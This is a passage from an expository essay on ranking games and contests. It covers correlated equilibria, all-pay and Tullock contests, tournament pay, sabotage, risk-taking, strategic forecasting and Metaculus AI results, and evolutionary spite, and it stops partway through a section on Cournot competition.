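Suppose three players all have the rank payoff vector (1, 0.3, 0). Their payoffs add up to 1.3 however they are ranked. Brandt and colleagues point out that every ranking game in which all players value the places alike is constant-sum, including all single-winner and single-loser games. One player can gain only if another loses, so no outcome is more wasteful than another when measured by total payoff.

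If players value places differently, an equilibrium can give them a lower total payoff than another outcome would. Suppose player 1 cares only about coming first, while player 2 is as happy with second place as with first. If player 2 finishes first and player 1 second, their payoffs add up to 1. If they swap places, their payoffs add up to 2. In a ranking game with n players, the total is always at least 1, because whoever comes first gets 1, and at most n − 1, because whoever comes last gets 0. With ten players, the total payoff in the best outcome could therefore be nine times the total in an equilibrium.

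Such totals assume that one player's satisfaction can be compared with another's, which Brandt and colleagues acknowledge is controversial. First place counts as 1 whether a player barely cares about it or cares about nothing else.

A mediator can sometimes recover part of the loss through a correlated equilibrium, an idea that Robert Aumann introduced in 1974. Let μ(a) be the probability that the mediator picks the combination of actions a. For every player i, every recommended action a_i and every alternative b_i, the following must hold:

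Σ μ(a_i, a_−i) · [u_i(a_i, a_−i) − u_i(b_i, a_−i)] ≥ 0.

Here u_i is player i's payoff, a_−i is the other players' actions, and the sum is over all combinations of those actions. The condition means that a player can't gain by disobeying its recommendation, given what that recommendation reveals about the other players' recommendations. Every Nash equilibrium is a correlated equilibrium in which the recommendations reveal nothing about each other.

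*On the Value of Correlation* (Ashlagi, Monderer and Tennenholtz, 2012) illustrates the benefit with a version of Aumann's original game, which is not a ranking game. Each cell gives the row player's payoff first.

| | b1 | b2 |
|---|---|---|
| a1 | 5, 1 | 0, 0 |
| a2 | 4, 4 | 1, 5 |

The two pure equilibria, (a1, b1) and (a2, b2), each have a total payoff of 6, and the mixed equilibrium has an average total of 5. Suppose a mediator picks one of the three cells other than (a1, b2) with equal probability and tells each player only its own action. If the row player hears a1, it knows that the column player has heard b1, so it gets 5 by obeying and 4 by disobeying. If it hears a2, the column player is equally likely to play b1 or b2, and either action gives the row player 2.5 on average. The same reasoning applies to the column player, so neither gains by disobeying. The average total is (6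 + 8 + 6)/3, or about 6.67. The mediator can't raise the total to 8 by always recommending (a2, b1), because the row player would switch to a1.

Ashlagi and colleagues turn these comparisons into two ratios:

- The mediation value is the highest total payoff in any correlated equilibrium divided by the highest total in any Nash equilibrium. It is 6.67/6, or 10/9, in this example.
- The enforcement value is the highest total payoff in any outcome divided by the highest total in any correlated equilibrium. It is 8/6.67, or 6/5, in this example.

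The mediation value measures how much a mediator could add by advising the players, and the enforcement value measures how much more it could add by compelling them. Ashlagi and colleagues proved that the mediation value is at most 4/3 when two players have two actions each, but has no upper limit with a third player or a third action. The enforcement value has no upper limit even in games with two players and two actions each.

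In ranking games, neither ratio can exceed n − 1, because every total lies between 1 and n − 1. Brandt and colleagues proved that both bounds are tight for every n above 2. With only three players, their proof for the mediation value requires at least one player to have more than two actions.

Their three-player example reaches the bound of 2. Players 1 and 3 care only about coming first, while player 2 is satisfied with first or second place. The table lists the players who get a payoff of 1; the others get 0.

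| Player 1 | Player 2 | Player 3 plays c1 | Player 3 plays c2 | Player 3 plays c3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a1 | b1 | 1 and 2 | 2 and 3 | 1 |
| a1 | b2 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| a2 | b1 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| a2 | b2 | 2 and 3 | 1 and 2 | 1 |

In every Nash equilibrium, player 3 plays c3, player 2 comes last, and players 1 and 3 each win half the time, for a total payoff of 1. Every outcome with a total payoff of 2 requires player 3 to play c1 or c2, but always playing either one is unstable. If player 3 always plays c1, the others respond with a1 and b1, and player 3 does better with c2. If it always plays c2, they respond with a2 and b2, and it does better with c1. Randomizing between c1 and c2 isn't stable either if players 1 and 2 choose independently. Player 3 would be willing to randomize only if the other two mismatched (a1 with b2, or a2 with b1) at least half the time, and it could then do better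 by playing c3.

Two coin tosses solve the problem. Players 1 and 2 both see the first coin and play a1 and b1 if it lands heads, or a2 and b2 if it lands tails. Only player 3 sees the second coin, and it plays c1 on heads and c2 on tails. Then:

1. Player 2 always gets 1, so it can't do better.
2. Player 1 knows what player 2 will do but not what player 3 will do, and wins half the time with either action.
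3. Player 3 wins half the time with c1 or c2. With c3 it would never win, because the other two always match.

The total payoff is now 2 every time. Players 1 and 3 still get 1/2 on average, and player 2 gets 1 instead of 0. Nobody is worse off, so in this case we can call the change an improvement without comparing one player's satisfaction with another's. Players 1 and 2 need the shared coin to match without becoming predictable to player 3, but player 3 could toss its own coin in place of the second one.

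Advice is nearly useless in the example for the enforcement value. Player 1 values second place as much as first, player 2 values only first place, and player 3 values second place at a small amount ε. In the best outcome, player 3 comes first and player 1 second, for a total payoff of 2, but player 2 could win by switching actions. Brandt and colleagues proved that no correlated equilibrium of this game has a total payoff above 1 + ε, so if ε is 0.01, the enforcement value is at least 1.98.

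No single game can reach both bounds, because the product of the two ratios is the best total divided by the best Nash total, and that quotient is at most n − 1. The extreme examples also require players with very different preferences over ranks. With more than three players, Brandt and colleagues add players who are content with any of the top three places, any of the top four, and so on. A group of developers who all want first place would be close to the constant-sum case, where a mediator can't raise the total.

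This is an exception to a broad result. Rudov, Sandomirskiy and Yariv (2026) proved in *Extreme Equilibria* that in almost all games, a Nash equilibrium in which three or more players randomize is never the best correlated equilibrium by an objective that has a unique optimum. If three players each randomize between two actions, all eight combinations occur, but a correlated equilibrium that is uniquely best by such an objective uses at most seven. "Almost all" excludes games with many equal payoffs, such as ranking games. The result also doesn't apply when the objective is total payoff and that total is constant, because then there is no unique optimum.

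### Resources spent on winning

Rank payoffs don't include the effort players make. Goldberg and colleagues observe that the organizer of a contest has to award all the prizes however little anyone achieves, so the players would do best as a group by making as little effort as possible. In equilibrium they usually make more, and the extra effort is a loss to them even if they are all equally satisfied with their places.

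In an all-pay contest, the player who makes the most effort wins the prize, and the losers don't get their effort back. Suppose two players compete for a prize of 1, and an effort of x reduces a player's payoff by x. There is no pure equilibrium. If one player chose an effort below 1, the other would choose slightly more. If one player chose 1, the other would make no effort, and the first could then win with almost none.

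The players therefore randomize. Let G(x) be the probability that the rival's effort is at most x. A player who chooses x gets an average payoff of G(x) − x, which must be the same for every effort level the player uses. Effort close to zero almost never wins and subtracts almost nothing from the payoff, so that common payoff must be 0. Then G(x) = x for every x between 0 and 1, so effort is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. Each player's expected effort is 1/2, and each wins half the time, so its expected payoff is 1/2 − 1/2 = 0. The players' combined expected effort equals the value of the prize.

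*The all-pay auction with complete information* (Baye, Kovenock and de Vries, 1996) proves that this is the only equilibrium for two equal players. With three or more equal players there are infinitely many equilibria, including some in which only two players ever compete. But in all of them, each player's expected payoff is zero and expected total effort equals the prize.

These are averages. *The incidence of overdissipation in rent seeking contests* gives the probability that the players together spend more than the prize is worth. It is 50% with two players and falls towards 44% as their number grows.

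Unequal players waste less effort. Suppose the prize is worth 2 to the strong player and 1 to the weak one. The formulas in Baye and colleagues imply that the strong player's effort is still uniform between 0 and 1, while the weak player makes no effort half the time and otherwise also chooses uniformly between 0 and 1. Their expected total effort is 3/4. The strong player's expected payoff is 1 and the weak player's is 0, whereas the strong player could have had 2 if nobody had competed. Effort accounts for 3/4 of the missing 1. The other 1/4 is lost because the weak player, which values the prize at 1 less, wins a quarter of the time.

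In a Tullock contest, a player who makes effort x while the others make a total effort of Y wins with probability x/(x + Y). For a prize of 1, its expected payoff is

x/(x + Y) − x.

A player's expected payoff is highest where the chance of winning rises at the same rate as effort, which means Y/(x + Y)² = 1. If all n players are equal, Y = (n − 1)x, so each player's effort is (n − 1)/n² and total effort is (n − 1)/n. Each player's expected payoff is then 1/n − (n − 1)/n² = 1/n². The table compares the two contests with drawing lots for the prize.

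| Method | Equal players | Expected effort each | Expected total effort | Expected payoff each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drawing lots | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Tullock contest | 2 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| All-pay contest | 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| Drawing lots | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Tullock contest | 10 | 0.09 | 0.9 | 0.01 |
| All-pay contest (symmetric equilibrium) | 10 | 0.1 | 1 | 0 |

Each player has the same chance of winning under all three methods. In the survey *The theory of contests*, Corchón uses this to explain why equal players would all be better off without the contest, since their effort only preserves the odds they already had. This isn't always true of unequal players. Corchón calculates that in a two-player Tullock contest, a player who values the prize more than about 2.4 times as much as its rival does better by competing than by tossing a coin for it.

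The amount of effort wasted depends on how much chance affects who wins. If the players' winning chances are proportional to the square roots of their efforts instead of the efforts themselves, two equal players each put in effort worth only 1/8 of the prize. *On Rent Dissipation in Dynamic Multi-battle Contests* (2026) examines series of battles, such as a best-of-five match, and proves that expected total effort is always less than the prize if the series can end after a finite number of battles. The upper limit on this effort approaches the full prize as the minimum number of battles needed to end the series increases.

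Players can also waste the full value of the prize without randomizing their strategies. In *Search Contests* (2026), each player pays for random draws until one is good enough to keep. With five players, a prize of 100 and a cost of 1 per draw, each player makes 20 draws on average. Together they spend an average of 100, so everyone's expected payoff is zero. These numbers don't depend on the quality of the draws.

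People in laboratory experiments often spend even more than the equilibrium amount. *Evolutionary equilibrium in contests* cites two surveys of this research and several experiments in which total spending exceeded the prize.

### When competition helps outsiders

The players' spending isn't always a loss to society. Baye and colleagues consider lobbyists whose spending goes to a regulator as bribes, so the money is transferred rather than lost. Firms in Cournot competition, where each decides how much to produce, may sacrifice profit by producing more, but their customers pay less. Corchón argues that a planner concerned with social welfare would stop a contest for monopoly rights but might subsidize one for research.

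Suppose each unit of effort produces b units of benefit for outsiders. Compared with drawing lots, two equal players in the all-pay contest lose 1 in total and outsiders gain b. In the Tullock contest, the players lose 1/2 in total and outsiders gain b/2. Either contest therefore does more good than harm if b is greater than 1, even though the players would prefer to draw lots.

An organizer may want as much effort as possible. Goldberg and colleagues mention spectators, who prefer a hard-fought race, and research contests such as the DARPA Grand Challenge. *From Monopoly to Competition* (2021) proves that even when organizers compete for contestants, it is an equilibrium for every organizer to choose the contest that extracts the most effort, provided that contestants gain less from such contests as more contestants enter.

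A stronger claim for rank scoring is that it can elicit the efficient amount of effort, which isn't necessarily the maximum. Lazear and Rosen (1981), in *Rank-Order Tournaments as Optimum Labor Contracts*, proved this for a firm whose workers care only about their average income minus the cost of their effort. A worker's output is its effort μ plus luck. Effort costs the worker C(μ), and each unit of output is worth V to the firm. Effort is efficient when one more unit would cost the worker V, or C′(μ) = V. Paying workers V for each unit of output achieves this.

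The firm can instead pay a fixed prize W1 to whichever of two equal workers produces more and W2 to the other. Let g(0) be the rate at which a little extra effort raises a worker's chance of winning when the two are level. Each worker increases its effort until

C′(μ) = (W1 − W2) · g(0).

If the firm sets the gap between the prizes at V/g(0), the right-hand side equals V, and the workers choose the efficient effort. Their effort depends only on the gap, while the level of the prizes determines whether they want to take part.

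For example, let effort cost μ²/2, let each unit of output be worth 1, and let g(0) be 0.5, as it is when luck is normally distributed with a standard deviation of about 0.56. The right gap is then 2, so the firm can pay the winner 2 and the loser nothing. Each worker produces 1 unit on average at a cost of 0.5, leaving a surplus of 0.5, the same as if the firm paid 1 per unit. A bigger gap would be wasteful. If it were 3, each worker would raise its effort to 1.5, and the surplus would fall to 0.375. In Lazear and Rosen's model, firms that compete for workers have to get the gap right, because a rival with a better one could hire their workers away. No such competition corrects a prize that arises by accident, such as the publicity that comes with first place.

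Even if piece rates do equally well, Lazear and Rosen argue, ranks can be preferable because judging which of two people did better is often easier than measuring how much each produced. They suggest that this is why firms pay salespeople by output but have executives compete for promotion. A vice-president's salary may triple on the day they become president, even though their skills haven't tripled. The high salary makes sense as a prize that motivated everyone who hoped for the job. The same argument applies to AI models that write essays or give advice, because users can say which answer they prefer more easily than they can put a value on either one.

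Ranks also cancel shocks that affect everyone. If a supervisor is too harsh or a test is unexpectedly difficult, the scores fall together and the order stays the same. Suppose each worker's own luck has a variance of 1 and the common shock has a variance of 9. The luck in a worker's absolute score then has a variance of 10, while the luck in the difference between two workers' scores has a variance of only 2. Without the common shock, the score's variance would be 1 and the comparison's would still be 2, because the comparison includes the rival's luck too.

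Green and Stokey (1983), in *A Comparison of Tournaments and Contracts*, compared tournaments with individual contracts for workers who dislike risk. If there is no common shock, individual contracts are better. The firm could replace any tournament with a contract that pays a fixed wage for each level of output, set to be as satisfying as the prizes would be on average for a worker with that output. The worker would have the same incentive with less risk, so the firm could pay less. If the common shock varies enough, the best tournament beats the best individual contracts. With enough workers, a tournament does as well as a firm that could observe the shock directly, because a worker's rank among thousands shows almost exactly how well they did after allowing for the shock.

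So rank scoring can have real advantages over absolute scores, but the efficiency result has several conditions beyond the right prize gap:

- **Chance must matter enough.** If luck in the worked example had a standard deviation of 0.1, the formula would call for a gap of about 0.35. No worker would spend 0.5 on effort for half of that, so the efficient outcome would not be an equilibrium. As luck disappears altogether, the tournament turns into an all-pay contest, as Baye and colleagues note.
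- **The players must be equal, or the organizer must adjust for the difference.** Lazear and Rosen show that when strong and weak workers meet at random, one type generally works too hard and the other not hard enough. Sorting them into separate leagues is difficult if only the workers know their own ability, because everyone would rather play in the strong league. If abilities are public, handicaps can restore efficient effort.
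- **The order must reflect what the organizer values.** In the model, the winner is by definition the worker with more output. If players can win in some other way, the prize will pay for that too.

### How sabotage breaks the result

The most direct way to win without producing more is to make a rival produce less. *Sabotage in Contests* (Chowdhury and Gürtler, 2015) defines sabotage as a deliberate and costly act that damages a rival's chance of winning. A worker on a piece rate has no reason to do this, since their pay depends only on their own output. In a tournament, lowering the rival's output by one unit helps a worker as much as raising their own by one unit.

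We can add sabotage to the worked example by letting each worker lower the other's output by s at a cost of s². With a prize gap of 2, the workers still choose an effort of 1, but each also chooses s = 0.5. The sabotage cancels out in the ranking, so each still wins half the time. Output falls from 1 to 0.5 per worker, while effort costs each worker 0.5 and sabotage costs 0.25. The surplus per worker drops from 0.5 to −0.25, so it would be better if nobody worked. The firm could reduce the sabotage by shrinking the gap, but that also reduces effort. The best gap is 2/3, which gives a surplus of only about 0.08 per worker, while a piece rate would still yield 0.5.

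Rank scoring does not lead to sabotage if sabotage is difficult enough. In the same example, if every unit of sabotage, including the first, reduced the saboteur's own payoff by 1.5, nobody would use it, because with a gap of 2 each unit is worth only 1. *Contests with multiplicative sabotage effect*, by Liu, Lu and colleagues, reaches a similar conclusion in a different model: equal players can achieve Lazear and Rosen's efficient outcome if sabotage is ineffective enough or lowers the saboteur's own payoff enough. In Build or Sabotage, sabotage is too effective, because an agent gives up 2 points to take 8 from its rival. If it took only 1 point from the rival, the saboteur would fall behind a builder, and building would be dominant even under rank payoff.

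Sabotage may hurt the strongest players most. According to Chowdhury and Gürtler, most sabotage targets the strongest contestant, and the possibility of sabotage reduces productive effort. Liu and colleagues find that the more productive player doesn't necessarily face more attacks, but their model has only two players, so neither has to choose a target. They also find that sabotage can be more intense when the players are closely matched.

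Chatbots that answer the same request separately have no opportunity to sabotage each other, but agents that trade in the same market or edit the same files do. In those settings, the organizer would need to make sabotage difficult, penalize it, or score each agent on its own results.

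## Risk-taking when only the order of finish counts

An agent that can't sabotage its rivals can still change its chance of beating them by choosing how much its own score varies. Suppose the leader scores 1 for certain and the trailing agent's score is normally distributed with mean m and standard deviation s. The trailing agent wins with probability

1 − Φ((1 − m)/s),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z.

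| Trailing agent's mean | Standard deviation | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 2.3% |
| 0 | 2 | 31% |
| −0.2 | 4 | 38% |

Under rank payoff, the trailing agent does best with the third row, which has a lower average score but more variance. It would do as well with a mean of −1 and a standard deviation of 4 as with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 2. If it were maximizing only its average score, it would be indifferent between the first two rows and reject the third.

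Under rank payoff, a trailing agent has an incentive to take risks because it loses nothing by falling further behind. An agent that is ahead has an incentive to avoid them. If its score is normally distributed with a mean of 1 and its rival scores 0 for certain, it wins 97.7% of the time with a standard deviation of 0.5 but only 69% of the time with a standard deviation of 2. It would accept a mean of 0.5 if that cut its standard deviation to 0.2, because it would then win 99.4% of the time.

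### How prizes set the direction

With more than two agents, the value of the middle places matters too. Suppose one agent always scores 0, another always scores 2, and a third has a mean score of 1. If the third agent's standard deviation is 0.5, it finishes first 2.3% of the time and last equally often. If its standard deviation is 2, both figures rise to 31%. The table shows its expected payoff for three values of second place.

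| Standard deviation | Second place worth 0 | Second place worth 0.5 | Second place worth 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.02 | 0.5 | 0.98 |
| 2 | 0.31 | 0.5 | 0.69 |

The middle of three agents should gamble if only the winner gets a prize, and play safe if only last place is penalized. Risk makes no difference when second place is worth exactly halfway between first and last.

A penalty for coming last doesn't make every agent cautious. An agent that expects to finish last gambles under either rule, because a failed gamble would still leave it last.

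### Choosing effort and risk together

In Lazear and Rosen's model, workers choose only how hard to work. In *Tournament Rewards and Risk Taking*, Hvide (2002) also let them choose how widely their output varies, and found that in the only equilibrium they take excessive risk and make little effort.

We can see why from the earlier example, in which the winner received a prize of 2, the loser received nothing, and each worker chose an effort of 1 and had an expected payoff of 0.5. Suppose one worker instead makes no effort and raises the standard deviation of its output from about 0.56 to 5.6, at no cost. It still wins 43% of the time, so its expected payoff rises to 0.86.

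If both workers had a standard deviation of 5.6, a little extra effort would raise a worker's chance of winning only a tenth as much as before, and each would choose an effort of 0.1 instead of 1. A bigger prize doesn't restore effort if workers can keep adding risk. *Evidence gathering under competitive and noncompetitive rewards* (2024) summarizes Hvide's prediction for winner-take-all tournaments as maximal risk and zero effort, whatever the gap between the prizes.

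Hvide's remedy is to give the highest prize to the worker with the most moderate output. This can sustain an equilibrium with high effort and low risk, but the organizer has to pass over the best result.

### Gambling without effort

In a model that Christian Seel and Philipp Strack published in 2013, each player's score starts at the same level and then moves at random. Players make no effort and choose only when to stop. A player whose score reaches 0 is bankrupt and stays at 0. Players see only their own scores, and whoever stops at the highest score wins.

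*Gambling in contests with regret* (2013) explains that if scores have no tendency to rise or fall, a player can choose when to stop so that the final score follows any distribution that never goes below 0 and averages no more than the starting score. Choosing when to stop therefore amounts to choosing how to spread final scores around a fixed average.

In equilibrium, a player's chance of winning must rise in proportion to its score, or some gamble would be worth taking. With n players who start at x₀, each wins with probability 1/n, so a final score of x must win with probability x/(n·x₀). It wins only if all n − 1 rivals stop lower. If F(x) is the probability that a given rival does so, then

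F(x)^(n−1) = x/(n·x₀).

When ten players each start at 100, the highest possible score is 1,000, but half of all final scores are below 2. Most players lose nearly everything gambling for a small chance of a very high score.

Nutz and Zhang (2021), in *Reward Design in Risk-Taking Contests*, extended the model to any set of prizes in which a worse place never pays more than a better one. They proved that each set has exactly one equilibrium, as long as scores don't tend to rise too fast, and that more unequal prizes make the equilibrium riskier. The table applies their formulas to ten players who start at 100. In the last column, scores drift down by 0.01 in each unit of time, with a standard deviation of 1.

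| Prizes | Highest possible score | Median score | Average of the best score | Average score with downward drift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First place only | 1,000 | 2 | 526 | 47 |
| Equal steps between places | 200 | 100 | 182 | 91 |
| Equal prizes for all but last | 111 | 111 | 111 | 98 |

Without drift, the average score is 100 in every row. With drift, every player could keep its 100 points by stopping at once, but when there is a single prize, the players gamble for so long that they lose more than half their points on average. Seel and Strack concluded that firms shouldn't pay their managers this way.

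A single prize has an advantage if the organizer needs only one good result. Nutz and Zhang give the example of an architecture competition, where only the winning design gets built. They prove that a single prize always maximizes the winner's expected score, whether scores tend to rise or fall.

### Very many players

When a contest has thousands of players, no single player can noticeably change the score needed to win a prize. Each can treat that score as fixed, which makes the game much easier to analyse. Mathematicians call the version with infinitely many players a mean-field game.

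*Large ranking games with diffusion control* (Ankirchner, Kazi-Tani and colleagues, 2023) studies players who control only how strongly their scores fluctuate, between a minimum and a maximum. At a fixed deadline, the top fraction of players all receive the same prize. With infinitely many players, there is an equilibrium in which each player makes its score fluctuate as much as possible below a threshold and as little as possible above it. If a large but finite number of players follow this rule, none can gain much by deviating, and the possible gain shrinks towards zero as their number grows. Each player therefore gambles like the trailing agent in the two-player example when its score is below the threshold, and is cautious like the leader when its score is above it.

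This result depends on what the players control. *Ranking Quantilized Mean-Field Games with an Application to Early-Stage Venture Investments* (Foguen Tchuendom, Firoozi and Breton, 2025) models start-ups that also compete to finish in the top fraction, but they choose costly effort and can't change how much luck affects them, so they can't gamble. *Mean Field Competition of Optimal Switching* (2026) reports that if players instead switch between separate modes of operation, a pure equilibrium may not exist even with infinitely many players.

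### Investors who compete for rank

Fund managers behave roughly as these models predict. *M6 Investment Challenge* (Staněk, 2024) cites a 1996 study by Brown and colleagues, which looked at managers whose pay depended on relative performance. Those who were doing badly at midyear tended to choose more volatile portfolios afterwards than those who were ahead.

An investor can also change its chances of winning by choosing how closely its results follow a rival's. Suppose two investors' scores each have a standard deviation of 1, and the leader's mean is higher by 1. If the scores are independent, the trailing investor wins 24% of the time. If their correlation is 0.9, it wins only 1.3% of the time, because the scores usually rise and fall together. The trailing investor should therefore choose different investments from the leader, while the leader should copy the trailing investor. Staněk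 attributes this prediction to Nieken and Sliwka.

The M6 challenge, a year-long contest among 163 teams, shows how this can work in practice. Teams chose among 100 stocks and funds, and the organizers ranked the teams by their returns relative to volatility. Prizes went to the top five over the year and the top three in each quarter. Staněk simulated a team that could not predict prices but adjusted its share of short positions (bets that a price will fall) according to its current rank. These adjustments made its returns follow those of other teams more closely or less closely, and substantially raised its chance of a top place. The portfolios that real teams submitted fit the same pattern.

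Skill may have had little to do with the final order. Staněk tested the hypothesis that all the teams had the same expected risk-adjusted performance and could not reject it (p = 0.926).

### Why a single prize distorts forecasts

Forecasting contests show the problem clearly, because a forecaster can take a risk simply by reporting a probability it doesn't believe. A scoring rule is proper if forecasters get their highest expected score by reporting their true beliefs. One example is the quadratic rule, which gives a score of

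1 − (y − x)²,

where y is the reported probability and x is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't.

*Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) considers two forecasters. The first believes an event has a probability of 0.8, and the second believes the probability is 0.9. If both report honestly, the first gets the better score only if the event doesn't happen, so it gives itself a 20% chance of winning. If it reports 0.95 instead, it gets the better score whenever the event happens, which raises that chance to 80%. Its expected quadratic score falls only from 0.84 to about 0.82.

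In Lichtendahl and Winkler's 2007 model, as Witkowski and colleagues describe it, two forecasters each report a probability for the same event, and each cares about a mix of its proper score and a bonus for beating the other. Forecasters who want to place well typically report more extreme probabilities than they believe.

The best distortion is sometimes a small one rather than a move to an extreme. Suppose three forecasters must estimate a number that is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and the closest wins. If all three honestly report 0.5, each wins a third of the time. If one of them reports 0.49 instead, that forecaster wins almost half the time.

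Competitors do use such strategies. Andrew Landgraf won a 2017 contest on the data-science platform Kaggle to predict college basketball results. He told Kaggle that he had modelled both the games and other entrants' likely submissions, then searched for the submission most likely to finish in the top five.

Distorted forecasts don't necessarily make the organizer's combined forecast worse. Witkowski and colleagues cite a 2013 result by Lichtendahl and co-authors that, in one common model, a simple average of strategic forecasts is more accurate than one of honest forecasts. They add that better ways of combining forecasts consistently beat simple averages and can make use of honest reports.

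### Restoring honesty with a lottery

Witkowski and colleagues proved that no contest can make honesty strictly best if the reports and events fully determine the winner. The events can turn out in only finitely many ways, so there are finitely many patterns of winning and losing. A forecaster has infinitely many possible reports, so two different reports must sometimes lead to the same pattern. A forecaster who believes one of them could then submit the other without reducing its chance of winning.

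Their solution is to award the prize by lottery. With n forecasters and scores between 0 and 1 from a proper rule, forecaster i wins with probability

1/n + (1/n) × (i's score − the average score of the others).

The expression in brackets is i's relative payoff. Since i can't affect the others' scores, it maximizes its chance of winning by maximizing its own expected score, which it does by reporting its true belief. In the example with beliefs of 0.8 and 0.9, the first forecaster expects to win 50.5% of the time by reporting 0.8 and 49.4% by reporting 0.95.

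The drawback is that luck largely determines who wins. With n forecasters, the best one has a higher chance of winning than anyone else, but never more than 2/n. With 100 forecasters, that is 2%, even for someone who is always right when everyone else is always wrong. Witkowski and colleagues proved that, for two forecasters and one event, no contest that rewards honest forecasting picks the better forecaster more reliably, under mild conditions.

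With many events, the organizer can hold a separate lottery for each one and give the prize to whoever wins the most lotteries. As the number of events grows, the probability that the best forecaster wins approaches 1. This result requires that the events be independent and that forecasters believe learning about one event would tell them nothing about the others.

The lotteries may also require a very large number of events. Suppose every event has a true probability of 0.8, one forecaster always reports 0.8 and the other always reports 0.94. It takes about 7,000 events for the lotteries to pick the better forecaster 95% of the time. If both forecasters report honestly, comparing their total quadratic scores would take only about 90 events, but a prize for the highest total wouldn't guarantee honesty.

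### The 2026 Metaculus results

The forecasting platform Metaculus uses a compromise between a single prize and payment by score. According to its *Scores FAQ*, a forecaster's peer score on a question is 100 times the average difference between the forecaster's logarithmic score and those of the other forecasters. This is a relative payoff based on a proper scoring rule. Forecasters are ranked by the sum of their peer scores, and each forecaster's share of the prize money is proportional to the square of that sum, or zero if the sum is negative.

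Sylvain explains in *New Tournament Scoring* that prize shares proportional to the sum, rather than its square, would have spread the money too thinly. When Metaculus applied the squared rule to past tournaments, the best forecaster received 21% of the prize money on average and the top ten received 73%.

Squaring still gives some reward for risk. A guaranteed total of 100 has a square of 10,000, while a coin toss between 0 and 200 has the same average total but an average square of 20,000. This matters less in a longer tournament, because the square of the expected total grows faster than the variance when questions are independent. Metaculus calls the method "essentially proper" when there are enough independent questions. An entrant who cares only about coming first still has the same incentive as in a winner-take-all contest.

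AI systems took first, second and fifth place against hundreds of entrants in the summer 2026 Metaculus Cup, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. No AI had won the cup before. Bots can't win prize money (Metaculus, 2026), though their developers may value the publicity of a high finish. There is no evidence that the winning bots exaggerated their forecasts. But a top place in a large field is weak evidence of average ability, because entrants with more variable scores are more likely to finish near the top or bottom. The human entrants also weren't necessarily the world's best. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), whose author works with a company that enters the cup, compares such placings to exhibition results.

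In a separate team comparison, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that ten professional forecasters beat the ten best bots by an average of 0.26 points per question. This is a statistical tie, since a gap at least that large would appear about 94% of the time if the teams were equally good (p = 0.935). The professionals' lead had been about 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. In the individual rankings, four of the ten professionals finished ahead of every bot.

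The two results are compatible. The cup shows that the best AI entrants can finish ahead of hundreds of competitors, and the team comparison shows that leading bots now do about as well as professionals on average. The tie holds only for the leading bots, since a team of all 274 bots trailed the professionals by about 12 points per question.

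## Relative payoff, spite and selection in small populations

Fund managers and forecasters who take extra risks do so because they want to rank highly. But agents can come to act as if relative payoff were their goal even when none of them cares about beating the others. This can happen in any small population where the more successful agents survive or are imitated.

Ania (2005), in *Evolutionary stability and Nash equilibrium in finite populations*, analyses a class of games in which an agent can lower its own payoff and still end up ahead of the others. Several agents work on a joint project whose result depends on the lowest effort anyone makes. Suppose each agent's payoff is twice the lowest effort in the group minus its own effort. If three agents all choose an effort of 10, each gets 10. If one of them cuts its effort to 9, it gets 9 and the other two get 8. The deviator loses 1 but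 the others each lose 2, so it now has the highest payoff in the group.

If the others copy it, all three get 9. A further cut to 8 has the same effect, and the decline can continue until nobody makes any effort and everyone gets 0. It stops there because an agent that raised its effort alone would lower its own payoff without improving the result. Under absolute payoff, every common level of effort is a strict equilibrium, since an agent loses by moving up or down alone, but selection destabilizes all of these equilibria except the one at zero effort.

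Spite is the willingness to lower one's own absolute score to lower a rival's by more. The first agent to cut its effort behaves as a spiteful agent would, though it may only have made a mistake. The biologist W. D. Hamilton asked in 1970 whether we should ever expect spite in animals.

Milton Friedman conjectured that firms survive roughly to the extent that they maximize profit. Schaffer (1989), in *Are profit-maximisers the best survivors?*, showed that this can fail when firms have market power. A firm that gives up some profit lowers its own chance of survival, but if it harms its rivals more than itself, it is still more likely to survive than they are.

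### Schaffer's condition

Biologists call a strategy evolutionarily stable if, once a whole population has adopted it, a small group of mutants playing anything else does worse. The original definition assumes an infinite population, in which an evolutionarily stable strategy always forms a Nash equilibrium. *Evolutionarily stable strategies for a finite population and a variable contest size* (Schaffer, 1988) extended the idea to finite populations, where a lone mutant faces different opponents from everyone else because the others face the mutant but it never faces itself.

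Let π(s′ | s, …, s) be the payoff to a player who chooses s′ when all the others choose s. Then s is a finite-population stable strategy if, for every alternative s′,

π(s | s′, s, …, s) ≥ π(s′ | s, …, s).

The left side is the payoff to a player who keeps to s when one rival has switched to s′, and the right side is the deviator's payoff. The link to relative payoff takes three steps:

1. The condition means that a deviator's relative payoff is never above 0.
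2. A player who keeps to s while everyone else does too has a relative payoff of exactly 0.
3. So s gives the highest relative payoff available against rivals who all play s, which makes everyone playing s a Nash equilibrium of the relative-payoff game.

The argument also works in reverse, so the two descriptions are equivalent. For an ordinary equilibrium, we compare a deviator's payoff before and after it switches, whereas for Schaffer's condition we compare its payoff with the other players' payoffs after the switch. In the joint project, the switch lowers the deviator's payoff from 10 to 9 but leaves the others with 8, so it fails the first comparison and succeeds in the second.

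### Two firms that compete on output

Suppose two firms with no costs choose their outputs in Cournot competition, and the price is 12 − Q, where Q is their combined output.

A firm that produces x against a rival's y earns x(12 − x − y). It maximizes this absolute profit by producing (12 − y)/2. If both firms follow this rule, each produces 4 units, the price is 4 and each earns 16.

The firm's relative payoff is the price times the difference in output, which we can rearrange:

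(12 − x − y)(x − y) = x(12 − x) − y(12 − y).

The firm controls only the first term, so its best output is 6 whatever its rival does. Both firms therefore produce 6, the price falls to zero and neither earns anything. Duersch and colleagues show that an action can be best against every rival action whenever relative payoff splits into one term for each player, as it does here.

If one firm raises its output from 4 units to 6 while the other stays at 4, the price falls to 2. The first firm's profit drops from 16 to 12, and its rival's drops from 16 to 8. Once both produce 6, neither earns anything. Either firm could then earn 9 by cutting its output to 3, but it would fall behind its rival, which would earn 18.

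The table also includes the case where the firms maximize their joint profit. The buyers' gain is the value they place on the goods minus what they pay.

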